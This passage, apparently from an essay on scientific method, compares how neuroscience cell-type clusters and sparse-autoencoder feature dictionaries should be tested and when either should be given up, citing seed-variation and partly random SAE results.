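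Someone who holds this view should give up a cell cluster if a large second dataset collected by a different method contains no matching cluster and the cells' shape and wiring show no boundary either. For a feature dictionary, the strongest counterevidence would be well-trained SAEs that keep finding different features and work equally well. Paulo and Belrose see their seed experiments as such evidence. A defender could answer that training had not reached the best solution, and better training methods could test that claim. The defender could also keep only the stable features, but would then have to give up the claim that one dictionary is complete.

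Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be good, just as a road map and a soil map of the same country can both be useful. Disagreement between seeds therefore does not refute this view. The view would be wrong about a particular dictionary if that dictionary were no more useful than an alternative that took much less compute to produce.

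The results of Korznikov and colleagues are therefore a bigger problem for the practical view than the seed experiments are. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well individual features pick out concepts such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The partly random dictionaries may be useful too, since the team still trained the rest of the weights, but if so, researchers have less reason to study the exact directions that a particular SAE has learned.

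On a third view, held by French and colleagues and by John Ngai, each cluster is a hypothesis. Researchers can then keep some clusters and reject others without judging the whole taxonomy. Each hypothesis should yield predictions, such as where the cluster's cells lie and which genes they express, and it loses support if adequate new data contradict them. The claim that mice lack Pax6 interneurons was such a hypothesis, and the comparison with primates refuted it.

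The tests are hard to carry out because marker genes often fail to separate a cluster from its closest neighbours. French and colleagues therefore expect that experimenters will struggle to target many clusters, and that researchers will have to merge or split some of them. Merging and splitting are sensible responses to new evidence, but a cluster is hard to refute if researchers can always redraw its boundaries. They can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would count as failure, as Li did by fixing the maximum error for a matching pair before measuring the three main settings.
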